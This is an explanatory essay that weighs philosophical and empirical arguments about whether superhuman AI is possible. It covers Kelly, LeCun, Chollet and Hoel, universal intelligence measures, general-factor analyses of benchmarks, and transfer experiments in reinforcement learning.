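Open problems avoid this difficulty if they really are open. The mathematician Paul Erdős left more than a thousand problems, which Thomas Bloom lists on a website. In October 2025 an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten of them. Bloom replied that "open" on his site meant only that he didn't know of a solution, and that GPT-5 had found existing papers that solved the problems.

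A stronger case followed in January 2026 with problem 728, about when one product of factorials divides another. GPT-5.2 produced an argument, and Aristotle, a system made by Harmonic, turned it into a proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The mathematician Terence Tao judged that AI had solved the problem more or less autonomously, after some feedback on an earlier attempt. People searching the literature found similar results proved by similar methods, but did not find this result.

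The largest and least settled claim comes from OpenAI, which on 6 October 2026 released 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model, as described in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Many come with Lean proofs. *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released*, in The Next Web, reports that they include a claimed proof of the Hodge conjecture, a famous unsolved problem, for one special class of geometric objects. OpenAI warns that results without a formal proof may contain errors. Where there is a formal proof, Lean confirms that the conclusion follows from the formal statement of the problem. Mathematicians still have to check that the formal statement correctly expresses the intended problem, and that the result is new and interesting.

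The verified results refute the claim that a machine can only repeat what people have told it. They are weaker evidence that machines have every kind of creativity. The philosopher Margaret Boden distinguishes combining familiar ideas, exploring an existing style or theory, and transforming the framework so that people can think things they could not think before. Solving an open problem with known techniques belongs to the first two kinds. Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, argues in *The Einstein AI Model* (2025) that benchmarks reward answers to questions someone else has asked, whereas great scientists ask questions that nobody had thought of or that seemed foolish at the time.

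This is a real gap in the evidence. A superintelligence that clearly outperformed the best scientists would have to choose good questions as well as answer them, and the value of a question may not be apparent for years. That makes the ability hard to train and test. But people eventually recognise good questions without a theory of how anyone thinks of them, so the difficulty comes from slow feedback, not from the lack of such a theory.

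## The argument that "smarter than human" has no meaning

The claim that nobody can build a machine smarter than people depends on what "smarter than people" means. The technology writer Kevin Kelly thinks it means nothing. In his 2017 essay *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, published in The Technium, he argues that intelligence has many dimensions, so there is no single scale on which a machine could surpass humans.

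Kelly's target is the picture of intelligence as a ladder, with small animals at the bottom, geniuses higher up and future machines above them. He asks in what order a parrot, a dolphin, a horse, a squirrel, an octopus and a gorilla would stand on it, and points out that nobody has a measurement that would settle the question. A squirrel can remember for years where it hid several thousand acorns, which no person could do, yet people are better than squirrels at most other things. His reasoning comes down to three premises:

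1. Intelligence consists of many abilities, and a mind can be strong in some and weak in others.
2. Nobody can combine these abilities into a single score without making arbitrary choices.
3. One mind can be smarter than another only if there is such a score.

Kelly also claims that no mind is general purpose. Human minds evolved to survive on one planet, and engineers can't maximise every quality of a design at once, so he expects AI systems to be specialists too. He predicts that they will exceed people in many ways, but that "no one entity will do all we do better". He compares this with physical work, where machines collectively outrun and outlift people, although no single machine beats an average person at everything.

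Kelly's claim that "smarter than human" has no meaning conflicts with his prediction that no one entity will do everything better than people. The prediction makes sense only if "doing everything better than people" has a meaning, and that phrase is close to the definition of superintelligence. Kelly also says that the chance of superhuman AI is small but greater than zero, and a meaningless statement has no probability. Whether the phrase has a meaning is therefore a separate question from whether specialisation rules out what it describes.

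### Whether human intelligence is general

In December 2025 the computer scientist Yann LeCun, who was then leaving Meta, said on a podcast that there is "no such thing as general intelligence". The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* describes the public argument that followed. LeCun said people are specialists who only seem general to themselves. He gave the example of chess, which he said people play badly because they can't hold enough continuations in memory.

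Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He accepted that any finite system has to specialise to some degree. But he argued that the architecture of a general system could in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data, and that the human brain comes close to this. Although people play chess imperfectly, he was more impressed that they had invented it.

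Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, including LeCun, answered in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) that real people have finite memory, time and attention, so they can handle only a tiny share of possible problems. A simple count supports them. A yes-or-no function of 60 bits has about 10¹⁸ possible inputs. For almost all such functions, the shortest complete description is about as long as the full list of answers, which is too long for any brain to store. But these functions have no pattern, and nobody has a use for them.

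The paper proposes a different goal for AI research, a system that can learn to outperform humans at any task they can do and can also learn useful tasks they can't. This is close to superintelligence, except that it concerns what a system can learn instead of what it can already do. LeCun's side therefore objects to the word "general" without denying that machines could surpass people. Fortune (2026) reported from Davos in January that the two men also agreed that current language models would not lead to human-level intelligence.

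### The no-free-lunch theorems

In a 2017 essay, François Chollet, who later designed the ARC puzzles, argued against the idea of an intelligence explosion, in which machines design ever better machines. He wrote that intelligence is always part of a wider system of body, environment and culture. Octopuses and humans are each good at being their own kind of animal, and a human brain in an octopus's body might not survive more than a few days. He cited a theorem to support the broader claim that there is no such thing as general intelligence.

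The no-free-lunch theorems concern averages over all possible problems. David Wolpert and William Macready published the best-known version in 1997. As an example, a forecaster knows whether it rained on Monday and Tuesday and has to predict Wednesday's weather. Each day is either dry or rainy, so there are eight possible sequences. One method predicts the same weather as Tuesday, another predicts the opposite, and a third always predicts a dry day.

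| Monday to Wednesday | Copy Tuesday | Reverse Tuesday | Always dry |
|---|---|---|---|
| DDD | right | wrong | right |
| DDR | wrong | right | wrong |
| DRD | wrong | right | right |
| DRR | right | wrong | wrong |
| RDD | right | wrong | right |
| RDR | wrong | right | wrong |
| RRD | wrong | right | right |
| RRR | right | wrong | wrong |
| Total right | 4 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 4 of 8 |

The tie is unavoidable because each record of Monday and Tuesday appears twice, once with a dry Wednesday and once with a rainy one, and any prediction is right in one case and wrong in the other. The same reasoning works for any number of days and any method, however clever.

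But the tie depends on giving all eight sequences equal weight. Suppose weather tends to persist, so that each sequence in which Wednesday matches Tuesday is three times as likely as each of the others. The first method is right 75% of the time, the second 25% and the third 50%. The real world has many such regularities, and a mind that learns them will do better than one that doesn't.

If the theorem showed that no machine can be smarter than a person, it would also show that no person is smarter than a lizard, since their average performance over all possible problems is the same. A commenter on The Intrinsic Perspective, neuroscientist Erik Hoel's newsletter, made this point.

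### Yudkowsky's answer to Chollet

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), set out the reply in more detail in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). He uses a coin that may be biased. After M heads and N tails, a rule due to Laplace gives the probability of heads on the next toss as

(M + 1) / (M + N + 2).

After four heads and no tails, for example, Laplace's rule gives heads a probability of 5/6. A rule that always gives 73% does well only with a coin that lands heads 73% of the time, whereas the estimate from Laplace's rule approaches the bias of any coin. With a fair coin, the estimate soon settles near one half, so Laplace's rule does almost as well as a rule that always gives 50%.

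Laplace's rule, in turn, misses patterns in the order of the tosses. If the coin keeps repeating heads, tails, tails, the rule's estimated probability of heads approaches one third, while a person notices the pattern and predicts every later toss. Each of these methods works in a wider range of orderly worlds than the one before, so "more general" has a meaning even though none works in every conceivable world.

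Yudkowsky applies this to Chollet's examples. No octopus could walk on the Moon, but people have, because the Moon shares enough regularities with the Earth for human reasoning to work there. A human brain might well fail to control eight arms directly, but people at a console could probably learn to steer an octopus-like robot, as they learned to fly aeroplanes.

Chollet also argued that children who grow up in the wild never develop human intelligence, and that much of this intelligence must therefore come from culture. Yudkowsky answers that evolution had no reason to prepare children for a situation that hardly ever arose. He adds that the program AlphaGo Zero surpassed centuries of human Go in three days by playing against itself. Go has fixed rules and an unambiguous winner, so this shows little about how fast a machine could acquire the rest of human culture. But needing culture is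 no obstacle for a machine that can learn from human writing, and one mind can still do better than another in an environment they both depend on.

### Trade-offs between abilities

Hoel accepts that the theorems give equal weight to possibilities that never occur. In The Intrinsic Perspective he relies on a looser principle, that any gain in one area brings some loss in another. He imagines a "superorganism" that resists heat better than the bacteria of deep-sea vents, multiplies faster than any microbe and hunts better than a pack of orcas. Anyone can define such a creature, but nothing could do all of this at once. Likewise, he thinks superintelligence is impossible because no single brain could play perfect Go, factor huge numbers, tell funny stories and bluff at poker.

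A superintelligence has to beat only humans, a single species with its own trade-offs, whereas the superorganism has to beat every specialist at its own speciality. A superintelligence could play Go less well than the best Go program and still play better than any person. Trade-offs prevent a design with fixed resources from being best at everything, but a machine can have more resources than a brain, and nobody has shown that brains make the best possible use of theirs.

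A computer system can also combine specialised parts. Goldfeder and colleagues, who stress the advantages of specialisation, describe models that send each query to the part best suited to it. They reasonably regard this as a form of specialisation, but the combined system would still have all the abilities of its parts. A program that can call up a chess engine, for example, can play chess without losing its skill at law.

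Hoel first published his essay in 2017 and has since added that individual AI systems can now do well at many tasks. He expects to see human-equivalent general AI in his lifetime but still thinks "true superintelligence" is impossible. He uses that term to mean something like omniscience, which is far more than outperforming the best humans.

### A universal scale

Kelly's second premise, that any single score would be arbitrary, has more support. The most ambitious attempt at a neutral score comes from Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). They define an agent's intelligence as its average success across all computable environments, with simpler environments counting for more:

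Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ), summed over every μ in E.

- π is the agent, described by how it acts after any history of observations and rewards.
- E is the set of all computable environments that give limited total reward, and μ is one of them.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, on a scale from 0 to 1.
- K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates the environment.
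- Υ(π) is the agent's score.

Each extra bit in the shortest program that describes an environment halves that environment's weight. This avoids the no-free-lunch tie, because orderly environments need shorter programs than patternless ones and so count for more. But no algorithm can calculate the length of the shortest program, K, in every case, and *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) acknowledges that this makes a practical test hard to build.

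The deeper problem is that the length of a program depends on the language it is written in. To calculate K, one has to choose a universal Turing machine, called the reference machine, to run the programs. Suppose agents P and Q do equally well everywhere except in two environments, a board game and a maze. P gets full reward in the game and none in the maze, and Q does the reverse. If the shortest program is 10 bits long for the game and 20 bits for the maze, P has the higher score. On another machine, with a built-in instruction for mazes, the lengths might be swapped, which would give Q the higher score.

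Switching machines changes K by at most a fixed number of bits, the length of a program that translates between them. This hardly matters when compressing a long file, but K is an exponent in this formula, so a difference of 100 bits can change an environment's weight by a factor of 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) concludes that the measure is "entirely subjective", even though Hutter helped to invent it.

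In *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Leike considers whether researchers could agree on a natural reference machine. They might accept only machines that need a short program to translate to or from some standard machine, but then someone has to choose the standard.

Other critics question giving simple environments more weight. Almost every environment needs a program longer than 100 bits, yet *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out that an agent's score depends almost completely on the few with programs of 100 bits or less. Legg and Hutter justify the weighting by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data, but *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects that justification. The best-known candidate for a neutral scale is therefore not neutral, though none of this proves that a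 neutral scale is impossible.

### Better at every task

Kelly's third premise is false, because one thing can surpass another without a single scale. A decathlete who beats a rival in all ten events wins under any scoring table that rewards better performances. Similarly, let aᵢ be a machine's score on task i and hᵢ the best human score. If aᵢ > hᵢ for every task, then

Σ wᵢaᵢ > Σ wᵢhᵢ

for any positive weights wᵢ. The choice of weights is still arbitrary, but it no longer affects the result. A system that does better than people at every task of interest is superhuman, whichever way anyone adds up the scores.

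The usual definitions of superintelligence already have this form. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (Chilson and Schwitzgebel, 2026) quotes two that don't mention intelligence as a single quantity. One is Good's, and the other is a later definition by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose superintelligence greatly exceeds humans "in virtually all domains of interest".

The words "of interest" are necessary. Leike and Hutter prove that every policy, or way of behaving, is Pareto optimal across all computable environments, which means that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. For any behaviour, however foolish, some environment rewards exactly that behaviour and punishes everything else. So no machine could beat people in every conceivable environment, just as people can't beat lizards in every one. The comparison has to be limited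 to tasks that someone cares about, such as proving theorems, diagnosing illnesses and writing programs.

### Mixed profiles

This reply fails when a machine is better at some tasks and worse at others. Suppose a machine scores 95 in mathematics and 40 at understanding everyday scenes, and a person scores 60 and 70. With equal weights, the machine leads 67.5 to 65. If mathematics counts for 40% of the total, the person leads 66 to 62. There may be no fact about which is smarter overall.

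Existing AI systems have profiles like this. Under standard conditions, GPT-6 Astra did much worse on the ARC-AGI-3 games, which people can solve, than on research-level mathematics. Chilson and Schwitzgebel call such a mixture "strange intelligence". They expect AI to combine superhuman abilities with errors that few people would make, because it works so differently from a brain. An image classifier, for instance, can misidentify a picture after a change too small for anyone to see. Chilson and Schwitzgebel warn against concluding from such errors that a system isn't intelligent, since people have blind spots too, such as optical illusions.

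Chilson and Schwitzgebel also argue that no formula could remove the arbitrariness. If one reasonable model gives a system an intelligence of 3.56, another equally reasonable model will give a very different number. This is a good objection to claims that a machine with a mix of strengths and weaknesses has reached some exact "level" of intelligence. It doesn't apply to a machine without significant weaknesses, which they accept would count as a superintelligence.

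They consider it much less likely than a machine with superhuman strengths and lasting gaps. But while a difference in design is a reason to expect different weaknesses, it doesn't imply that engineers can never fix them. The rapid rise in scores on the ARC-AGI-3 games shows how quickly some weaknesses can shrink.

A definition that requires superiority at only "nearly all" tasks has another problem, because whether a system meets it depends on how one counts tasks. Arithmetic could be one task or a thousand, and a single exception such as "understanding people" might cover half of working life. The boundary of superintelligence is therefore vague, but vague words can still have clear cases, just as some people are clearly bald even though no exact number of hairs marks the limit.

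### Intelligence relative to a set of tasks

Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, concludes that statements about AGI are undefined until someone specifies the tasks, how often each occurs, how to measure performance and what resources the system may use. One of the paper's requirements, breadth, is that

Pr[performance of A on τ ≥ θ] ≥ 1 − δ,

where A is the system, τ is a task drawn at random from the chosen distribution, θ is the pass mark and δ is the permitted failure rate.

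Majumdar shows that a system can meet this requirement for one distribution and fail it for another. Suppose the permitted failure rate, δ, is 5%, and a system passes every task in the distribution. If 6% of the probability moves to a task that the system can't do, it passes only 94% of the time and no longer qualifies. The paper calls such shifts "arbitrarily small", but the proof works only for shifts larger than δ. After a shift of 1%, this system would pass 99% of the time and still qualify.

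These theorems are about whether a system reaches a fixed pass mark, not whether it does better than a person. If a machine beats people at every task in a set, its average score is higher than theirs under every distribution over that set, so changing the distribution can shrink its lead but can't reverse it.

People can also supply the details Majumdar asks for, as the Forecasting Research Institute did when it defined AGI for its 2026 survey. The definition is precise enough for a forecast based on it to be right or wrong, even if someone might prefer different numbers.

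Majumdar also proves that no algorithm can correctly decide, for every possible system, whether it is an AGI. As with the halting problem, particular cases may still be easy to decide.

### Machines larger than people

Garfinkel, Brundage and colleagues (2017), in *On the Impossibility of Supersized Machines*, parody several arguments against superintelligence by applying them to size. They published the paper on April Fools' Day, and it "proves" in seven ways that no machine can be larger than a human. Five of the seven have close counterparts in the debate about intelligence:

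| Argument about size | Counterpart about intelligence |
|---|---|
| Biologists don't fully understand how bodies grow, so nobody can build a large machine | People can't build what they can't explain |
| Height, weight and volume are all measures of size, so "larger than human" has no meaning | Intelligence has many dimensions, so "smarter than human" has no meaning |
| People can stand on one another's shoulders, so they can already be any size | People can think about anything, so nothing could be smarter |
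| A machine and a person together are larger than the machine alone | People working with AI will always surpass AI alone |
| No machine can be "larger than life" | No machine can really think or feel |

Ships are larger than people, so any argument that implies they can't exist is faulty. The second row shows the flaw in Kelly's argument about meaning. Size has many measures, and no formula for combining them is uniquely correct, but an ocean liner is larger than a person on all the usual ones. The parody also shows the flaws in the first and last arguments in the table. Builders can make something large without a theory of human growth, and a ship's length doesn't depend on whether it is "larger than life".

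The comparison with size works differently for the fourth argument, because adding a person always increases the total size, but adding a weak chess player to a strong program can make the team play worse. In either case, the machine alone may still exceed the person alone.

The parody is less useful against the argument from Gödel's theorem. Garfinkel and colleagues mock that argument with a page of irrelevant equations about quantum mechanics, but they offer no argument about size with the same structure as Lucas's or Penrose's. Answering Lucas or Penrose requires finding the faulty step in their arguments.

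The parody also doesn't show that superintelligence is possible. Everyone has seen things larger than a person, but nobody has seen anything that outperforms the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. Size also has only a few measures, and they are closely connected, so a shipbuilder who makes a hull longer, wider and taller also increases its volume. A lamp post is an exception because it is taller than a person but much thinner. Kelly in effect predicts that every AI will be like the lamp post, ahead of humans on some measures and behind on others. People's scores on different mental tests tend to rise and fall together, but that doesn't guarantee that a machine's abilities will.

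## The argument that gains in one ability do not carry over to others

Machines might go on beating people at one task after another without any machine ever becoming generally capable. A program that improves at chess gets no better at law. The philosopher Susan Schneider calls machines with such uneven abilities "savant systems", and they resemble the "strange intelligence" that Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect. Turned into an argument against superintelligence, the idea runs:

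1. A superintelligence must outperform the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks.
2. When developers improve a system at one task, it gains little or nothing at others.
3. There are too many tasks, and new ones appear too often, for developers to train a system on each of them.
4. So nobody can build a superintelligence.

Unlike Kelly, someone who argues this way can accept that "smarter than human" has a clear meaning. They dispute the third premise of the case for possibility, claiming that people could never do all the work needed to build a superintelligent AI.

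### The general factor in people

People who do well on vocabulary tests also tend to do well on tests of memory and spatial reasoning. Psychologists measure these links with correlation, which is 1 when two sets of scores rise together in perfect proportion and 0 when they have no linear relationship. Ilić and Gignac (2024), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, put the average correlation between people's scores on different mental tests at about 0.45 to 0.50. A general factor is a single statistical dimension that accounts for much of the variation across many different tests. In people, it usually accounts for 40 to 50% of that variation.

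A small case shows how researchers extract it. Suppose that many people take three tests, and that every pair of tests has a correlation of 0.6. The researchers rescale each test so that its variance, a measure of how widely the scores spread, is 1. The three tests then have 3 units of variance between them. Next, the researchers look for the weighted sum of the scores that varies most from person to person, with the rule that the squares of the weights must add up to 1. Since the tests are all alike here, the best weights are equal, at 1/√3 each, and the variance of the sum is

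⅓ × (1 + 1 + 1 + 6 × 0.6) = 2.2.

(The 6 comes from counting each of the three pairs twice.) This sum, called the first principal component, accounts for 2.2 of the 3 units, or about 73%. If the tests were uncorrelated, it would account for only 1 unit, or 33%.

A related method, factor analysis, counts only the variance that the tests share. For the same three tests it gives 60%, so percentages from the two methods are not directly comparable.

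A general factor describes how members of a group differ from one another. It doesn't show that practising vocabulary makes anyone better at spatial puzzles. Chilson and Schwitzgebel point out that IQ tests at best track a wider set of abilities in one species.

### The general factor in AI models

Ilić and Gignac looked for the same pattern in language models by treating each model as a test-taker. They collected the scores of 591 models on 12 tests of reading, knowledge, mathematics and everyday reasoning. Scores on every pair of tests were positively correlated, with an average correlation of 0.73, and a general factor accounted for about 66% of the variance. Both figures are higher than in people. They warn that the result may be inflated because the tests were less varied than a full human test battery and included no spatial tasks. They also leave open whether the factor reflects intelligence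 or only accumulated expertise.

*Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) analysed the scores of 77 models from 21 families on eight tests. The first principal component was close to an average of all eight scores. Together with two smaller components, which mostly reflected reasoning and programming, it explained about 97% of the variance.

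More recent analyses cover newer models and different tests. They include Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) and *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026).

| Study | Models | Tests | Variance on the main dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% (factor) |
| Ruan and colleagues | 77 | 8 | nearly 80% (component) |
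| Epoch AI | those with at least 8 scores | benchmarks created since 2023 | about 50% (component) |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | 75% (factor) |
| *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* | 19 | 5 | 90% (component) |

The figures depend heavily on the choice of tests. The highest comes from only five tests, and the lowest from a collection that includes tests of operating a computer, playing games and understanding video. Even *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* reports a correlation of 0.04 between one test of programming and one of difficult general knowledge, though too few models were tested on both for that number to mean much.

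Not every study has found a single factor. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes an early study by Burnell and colleagues that found an average correlation of 0.56 and settled on three factors. The *ADELE technical blog* attributes such conflicts to researchers applying factor analysis without meeting its preconditions, such as a set of tests broad enough to cover most aspects of intelligence.

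### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Because models tend to improve on many tests at once, Epoch AI combines the results into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to Epoch AI's *Overview*, it draws on 41 benchmarks. Simply averaging the scores would not work, since few models have taken all the same tests and some tests are much harder than others. Epoch AI's *Methodology* instead gives a formula for the score that a model should get on a benchmark:

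expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D))).

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope, which determines how sharply scores rise as capability passes the difficulty. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. A computer estimates all these numbers together by choosing values that fit the known scores. Two models that never took the same test can still be compared through other models that took tests in common with each.

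WeirdML and ARC-AGI, for example, both have a difficulty of 145.4, but their slopes are 0.08 and 0.21. A model with a capability of 150 should score 59% on WeirdML and 72% on ARC-AGI. The units are arbitrary. Epoch sets Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150, which fixes the scale for every other model and benchmark.

The formula assumes that one dimension is enough to describe a model's ability. It predicts actual scores well, which gives the assumption some support, but a model with a high index can still be weak in some areas. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* therefore gives separate figures for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. A model with 160 in mathematics and 155 overall does better in mathematics than its other results would suggest. Epoch AI also notes that a highly specialised model may get a low index despite being very capable in its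 own field. The index compares models only with one another, so it does not show whether a model outperforms people.

### Why correlation does not prove transfer

Suppose skill in mathematics depends only on training in mathematics, and skill in law only on training in law. A small developer gives its model one unit of each kind of training, a medium-sized developer gives two of each, and a large developer gives three of each. Scores in mathematics and law will correlate perfectly across the three models, even though neither kind of training helps with the other subject.

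Real models differ in much the same way. Ruan and colleagues found that within a family of models, the first component rises almost linearly with the logarithm of the computing power used in training. Larger models are usually trained on more text of every kind, and newer ones also benefit from better methods and more data. Epoch AI found a median correlation of 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories, not far below the 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, but cautions that release dates account for much of the correlation. If a comparison includes both GPT-2 XL from 2019 and Claude Opus 4.5 from 2025, the newer model will score higher on almost any test.

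Epoch AI describes two worlds that would produce nearly the same scores. In the "deep" world, a single underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so a developer who improves that ability improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" world, each ability needs its own work, and models get better at everything because customers want them to and developers pay for the work.

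Gains in one ability have carried over to others in some AI systems but not in all. AlphaGo could play Go and nothing else. But language models trained to predict the next word of ordinary web text began to beat specialised programs at many language tasks.

The second component in Epoch's data separates Anthropic's Claude models from the rest. Models that score highest on this "Claudiness" component are relatively good at working through tasks on a computer and relatively poor at vision and advanced mathematics. Anthropic had concentrated on programming in which a model works by itself for long periods, and this did not automatically make its models exceptional at mathematics. Epoch regards this pattern as only weak evidence for the contingent world, partly because the component is barely distinguishable from noise.

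### Training on one subject and testing on others

A better test is to train a model on one subject and measure how its performance on others changes. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) did this in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, using Alibaba's language model Qwen3-14B-Base. They trained two copies of it on mathematics alone. They trained one by supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate worked solutions, here written by a larger model. They trained the other by reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own solutions and gets a reward when the final answer is correct.

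Reinforcement learning raised the model's score on a mathematics competition from 13% to 56%, on programming from 30% to 41%, and on graduate-level science questions from 43% to 58%. The copy that imitated solutions improved about as much in science, but its programming score fell to 22% and its instruction-following score fell from 69% to 42%. So the same subject matter helped or harmed other abilities depending on how the model learned it.

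In *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* (2026), a model trained by reinforcement learning on a reasoning task also improved on other tasks. Extra training alone does not seem to explain these gains. Models that imitated correct proofs learned the original task but did not improve on others, and neither did models that received rewards unrelated to whether their answers were right.

*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found a more uneven pattern. The researchers trained the same Qwen model and one of Google's Gemma models with reinforcement learning on 48,000 mathematics problems. The table gives scores before and after training, in per cent.

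| Test | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2025) | 14.0 → 25.2 | 17.4 → 21.8 |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 29.4 → 35.3 | 30.5 → 30.8 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA-Diamond) | 42.4 → 47.3 | 38.1 → 35.9 |
| Planning (ACPBench) | 54.3 → 66.1 | 69.3 → 65.0 |
| Using software tools (ToolUse) | 30.9 → 22.7 | 43.3 → 52.6 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 66.2 → 59.6 | 69.3 → 68.1 |

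Both models got better at mathematics, but one also got better at planning and worse at using software tools, while the other did the opposite. When Cheng and colleagues added 5,000 programming problems to Qwen's training, it became better at programming but no better at using tools.

The two studies also show how unreliable these measurements are. Huan and colleagues reported that Qwen's planning score rose from 11% to 65% after training only on mathematics. Cheng and colleagues recorded almost the same final score, but a starting score of 54%. Most of the apparent gain in the first study therefore probably came from how the researchers had prompted or marked the model before this training.

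Cheng and colleagues explain the mixed results by the strategies that a model prefers. In a simplified mathematical model, they show how practice on one problem changes the choice of strategy on another. If practice multiplies the odds of choosing a strategy by r, then on a different problem

new odds = old odds × rᶜ,

where c measures how similar the two problems look to the model. Suppose a model is equally likely to try algebra or trial and error on a new problem. Practice on an old problem has multiplied the odds of algebra by 9, and c is ½. The odds of algebra on the new problem then triple, so the model chooses it 75% of the time. That helps if algebra works. If only trial and error works, the model's chance of choosing the right approach has fallen from 50% to 25%.

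According to this account, reinforcement learning mostly changes how often a model uses strategies it already has. Cheng and colleagues compared 16 answers to each of 240 questions before and after training. Only about 13% of the answers given after training used an approach that was missing from the earlier ones, and the model may already have had some of those approaches but used them too rarely for them to appear in 16 attempts.

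These results contradict the second premise if it means that abilities never carry over, but they support a weaker version. *How and Why LLMs Generalize* (2025) likewise found that training on mathematics alone produced limited gains in other areas. The Qwen and Gemma models were also small by current standards. Both had already learned from a vast range of text, so the experiments reveal little about how much of a model's breadth comes from that earlier training.

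### Failures beside expert performance

People who argue against generality also cite odd mistakes. In 2024, chatbots that could pass professional exams often miscounted the letter r in "strawberry". Counting letters is trivial for a person who can see the spelling, but these chatbots processed text in chunks of several letters, which made the task awkward. Later models that reason at length before answering usually get the count right.

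Chilson and Schwitzgebel warn against treating such errors as proof that a system isn't intelligent, but they add that a high score on one kind of test doesn't show that the system has broad abilities. They also cite experiments by Andrew Ilyas and colleagues on image classifiers that can be fooled by tiny changes to a picture. The classifiers were responding consistently to real features of the images that people cannot see, and those features may help them classify ordinary pictures correctly.

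Go provides a more serious example, because the machine fails at the same task it excels at. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained programs to find weaknesses in KataGo, a leading Go program. Although these programs did not play Go well, they won more than 97% of their games against KataGo at settings that make it stronger than any human. One method was to get KataGo to link its stones in a large ring and then surround the ring, a threat KataGo did not detect until too late.

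The same attack worked against other superhuman Go programs. Human experts could learn it and win consistently without a computer's help. Wang and colleagues still found the underlying weakness in versions of KataGo that had trained against the attack.

A system can be far better than people in ordinary play and still lose to them in positions unlike those it has learned from. A program that any expert can beat with a known trick does not clearly outperform the best humans at Go, at least against opponents who know the trick. This is a problem for claims of superintelligence that rest on average scores. However, the attackers could practise against a fixed copy of the program as often as they liked. Nobody can do that with a human champion, who would also start to change her play after a few strange defeats. A system that learned from its own losses could do the same, and the experiment gives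 no reason to think that such a system is impossible.

### How much transfer superintelligence would need

A superintelligence would not need every ability to improve every other. Suppose, for illustration, that there are 10,000 intellectual tasks and that a system must beat the best humans at 95% of them. With no transfer, developers would have to train it on 9,500 tasks. If training on each task also brought 19 others up to the required level, with no overlap, 475 would be enough. More transfer reduces the work, but even without any, a fixed list of tasks that can be trained takes a finite amount of work.

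Epoch AI doubts that anything in principle prevents developers from training models in every ability. But if gains in one ability do not carry over to others, developers would have to pay for every improvement, and progress would continue only while funding lasted. Superintelligence could then be very expensive but still possible.

People also depend on specialised training. A surgeon's skill does not make her a good tax lawyer, and the best people in each field have usually spent decades in it. A machine that combined specialised parts would not need to transfer skills between fields any better than people do.

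A superintelligence would still need transfer for two kinds of task. The first is problems that appear after training ends, to which it would have to adapt at least as well as the best human with similar preparation. Rising scores on the ARC-AGI-3 games suggest that machines are improving at this in small, artificial settings. The second is tasks such as choosing a research programme or judging whether a political reform will work, where feedback comes too slowly for developers to reward correct answers. For these, a machine would have to apply judgement learned elsewhere. A critic could defend the argument by showing that this judgement can never carry over from tasks with checkable answers, but experiments with mathematics and programming tests cannot show that, because those tests have checkable answers too.

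## The argument that the human level is the maximum

Even if machines could match people at everything, they might stop improving there. The case that superintelligence is possible assumes that human performance is not the maximum, and Kelly asks in The Technium what evidence supports that assumption. He writes that temperature, space, time and speed are all finite as far as science knows, so reason is probably finite too.

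Intelligence may have a limit, but that limit could be far above the human level. Nothing travels faster than light, for example, yet even the fastest animals are nowhere near that speed. Anyone who claims that the human level is the maximum has to explain why the limit would be at the point one species happened to reach. Some writers appeal to the universality of human understanding, others to the physical resources that anything better would require, and others to the fact that machines learn from people.

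### Universal explainers

The physicist David Deutsch believes that people can in principle understand anything that any mind can understand. He explained why to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *David Deutsch*, and a forum discussion, *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI*, quotes the version in his book *The Beginning of Infinity*. The argument runs:

1. A brain can run any program, given enough time and memory.
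2. So brains and other computers differ in their hardware only in speed and memory.
3. People can add to both, as they have done for centuries with pencil and paper.
4. If something were still beyond human understanding after that, the world would not be fully explicable, and believing in such a thing is like believing in the supernatural.
5. So no alien or machine can understand anything that people could not.

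Deutsch was answering the astrophysicist Martin Rees, who suggested that parts of reality may be as far beyond human brains as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee's. Deutsch was not arguing against AI. In the talk *Knowledge Creation and its Risks* (Deutsch and Siskin), he calls AGI inevitable, though very hard and not imminent, and says that AGIs will be people.

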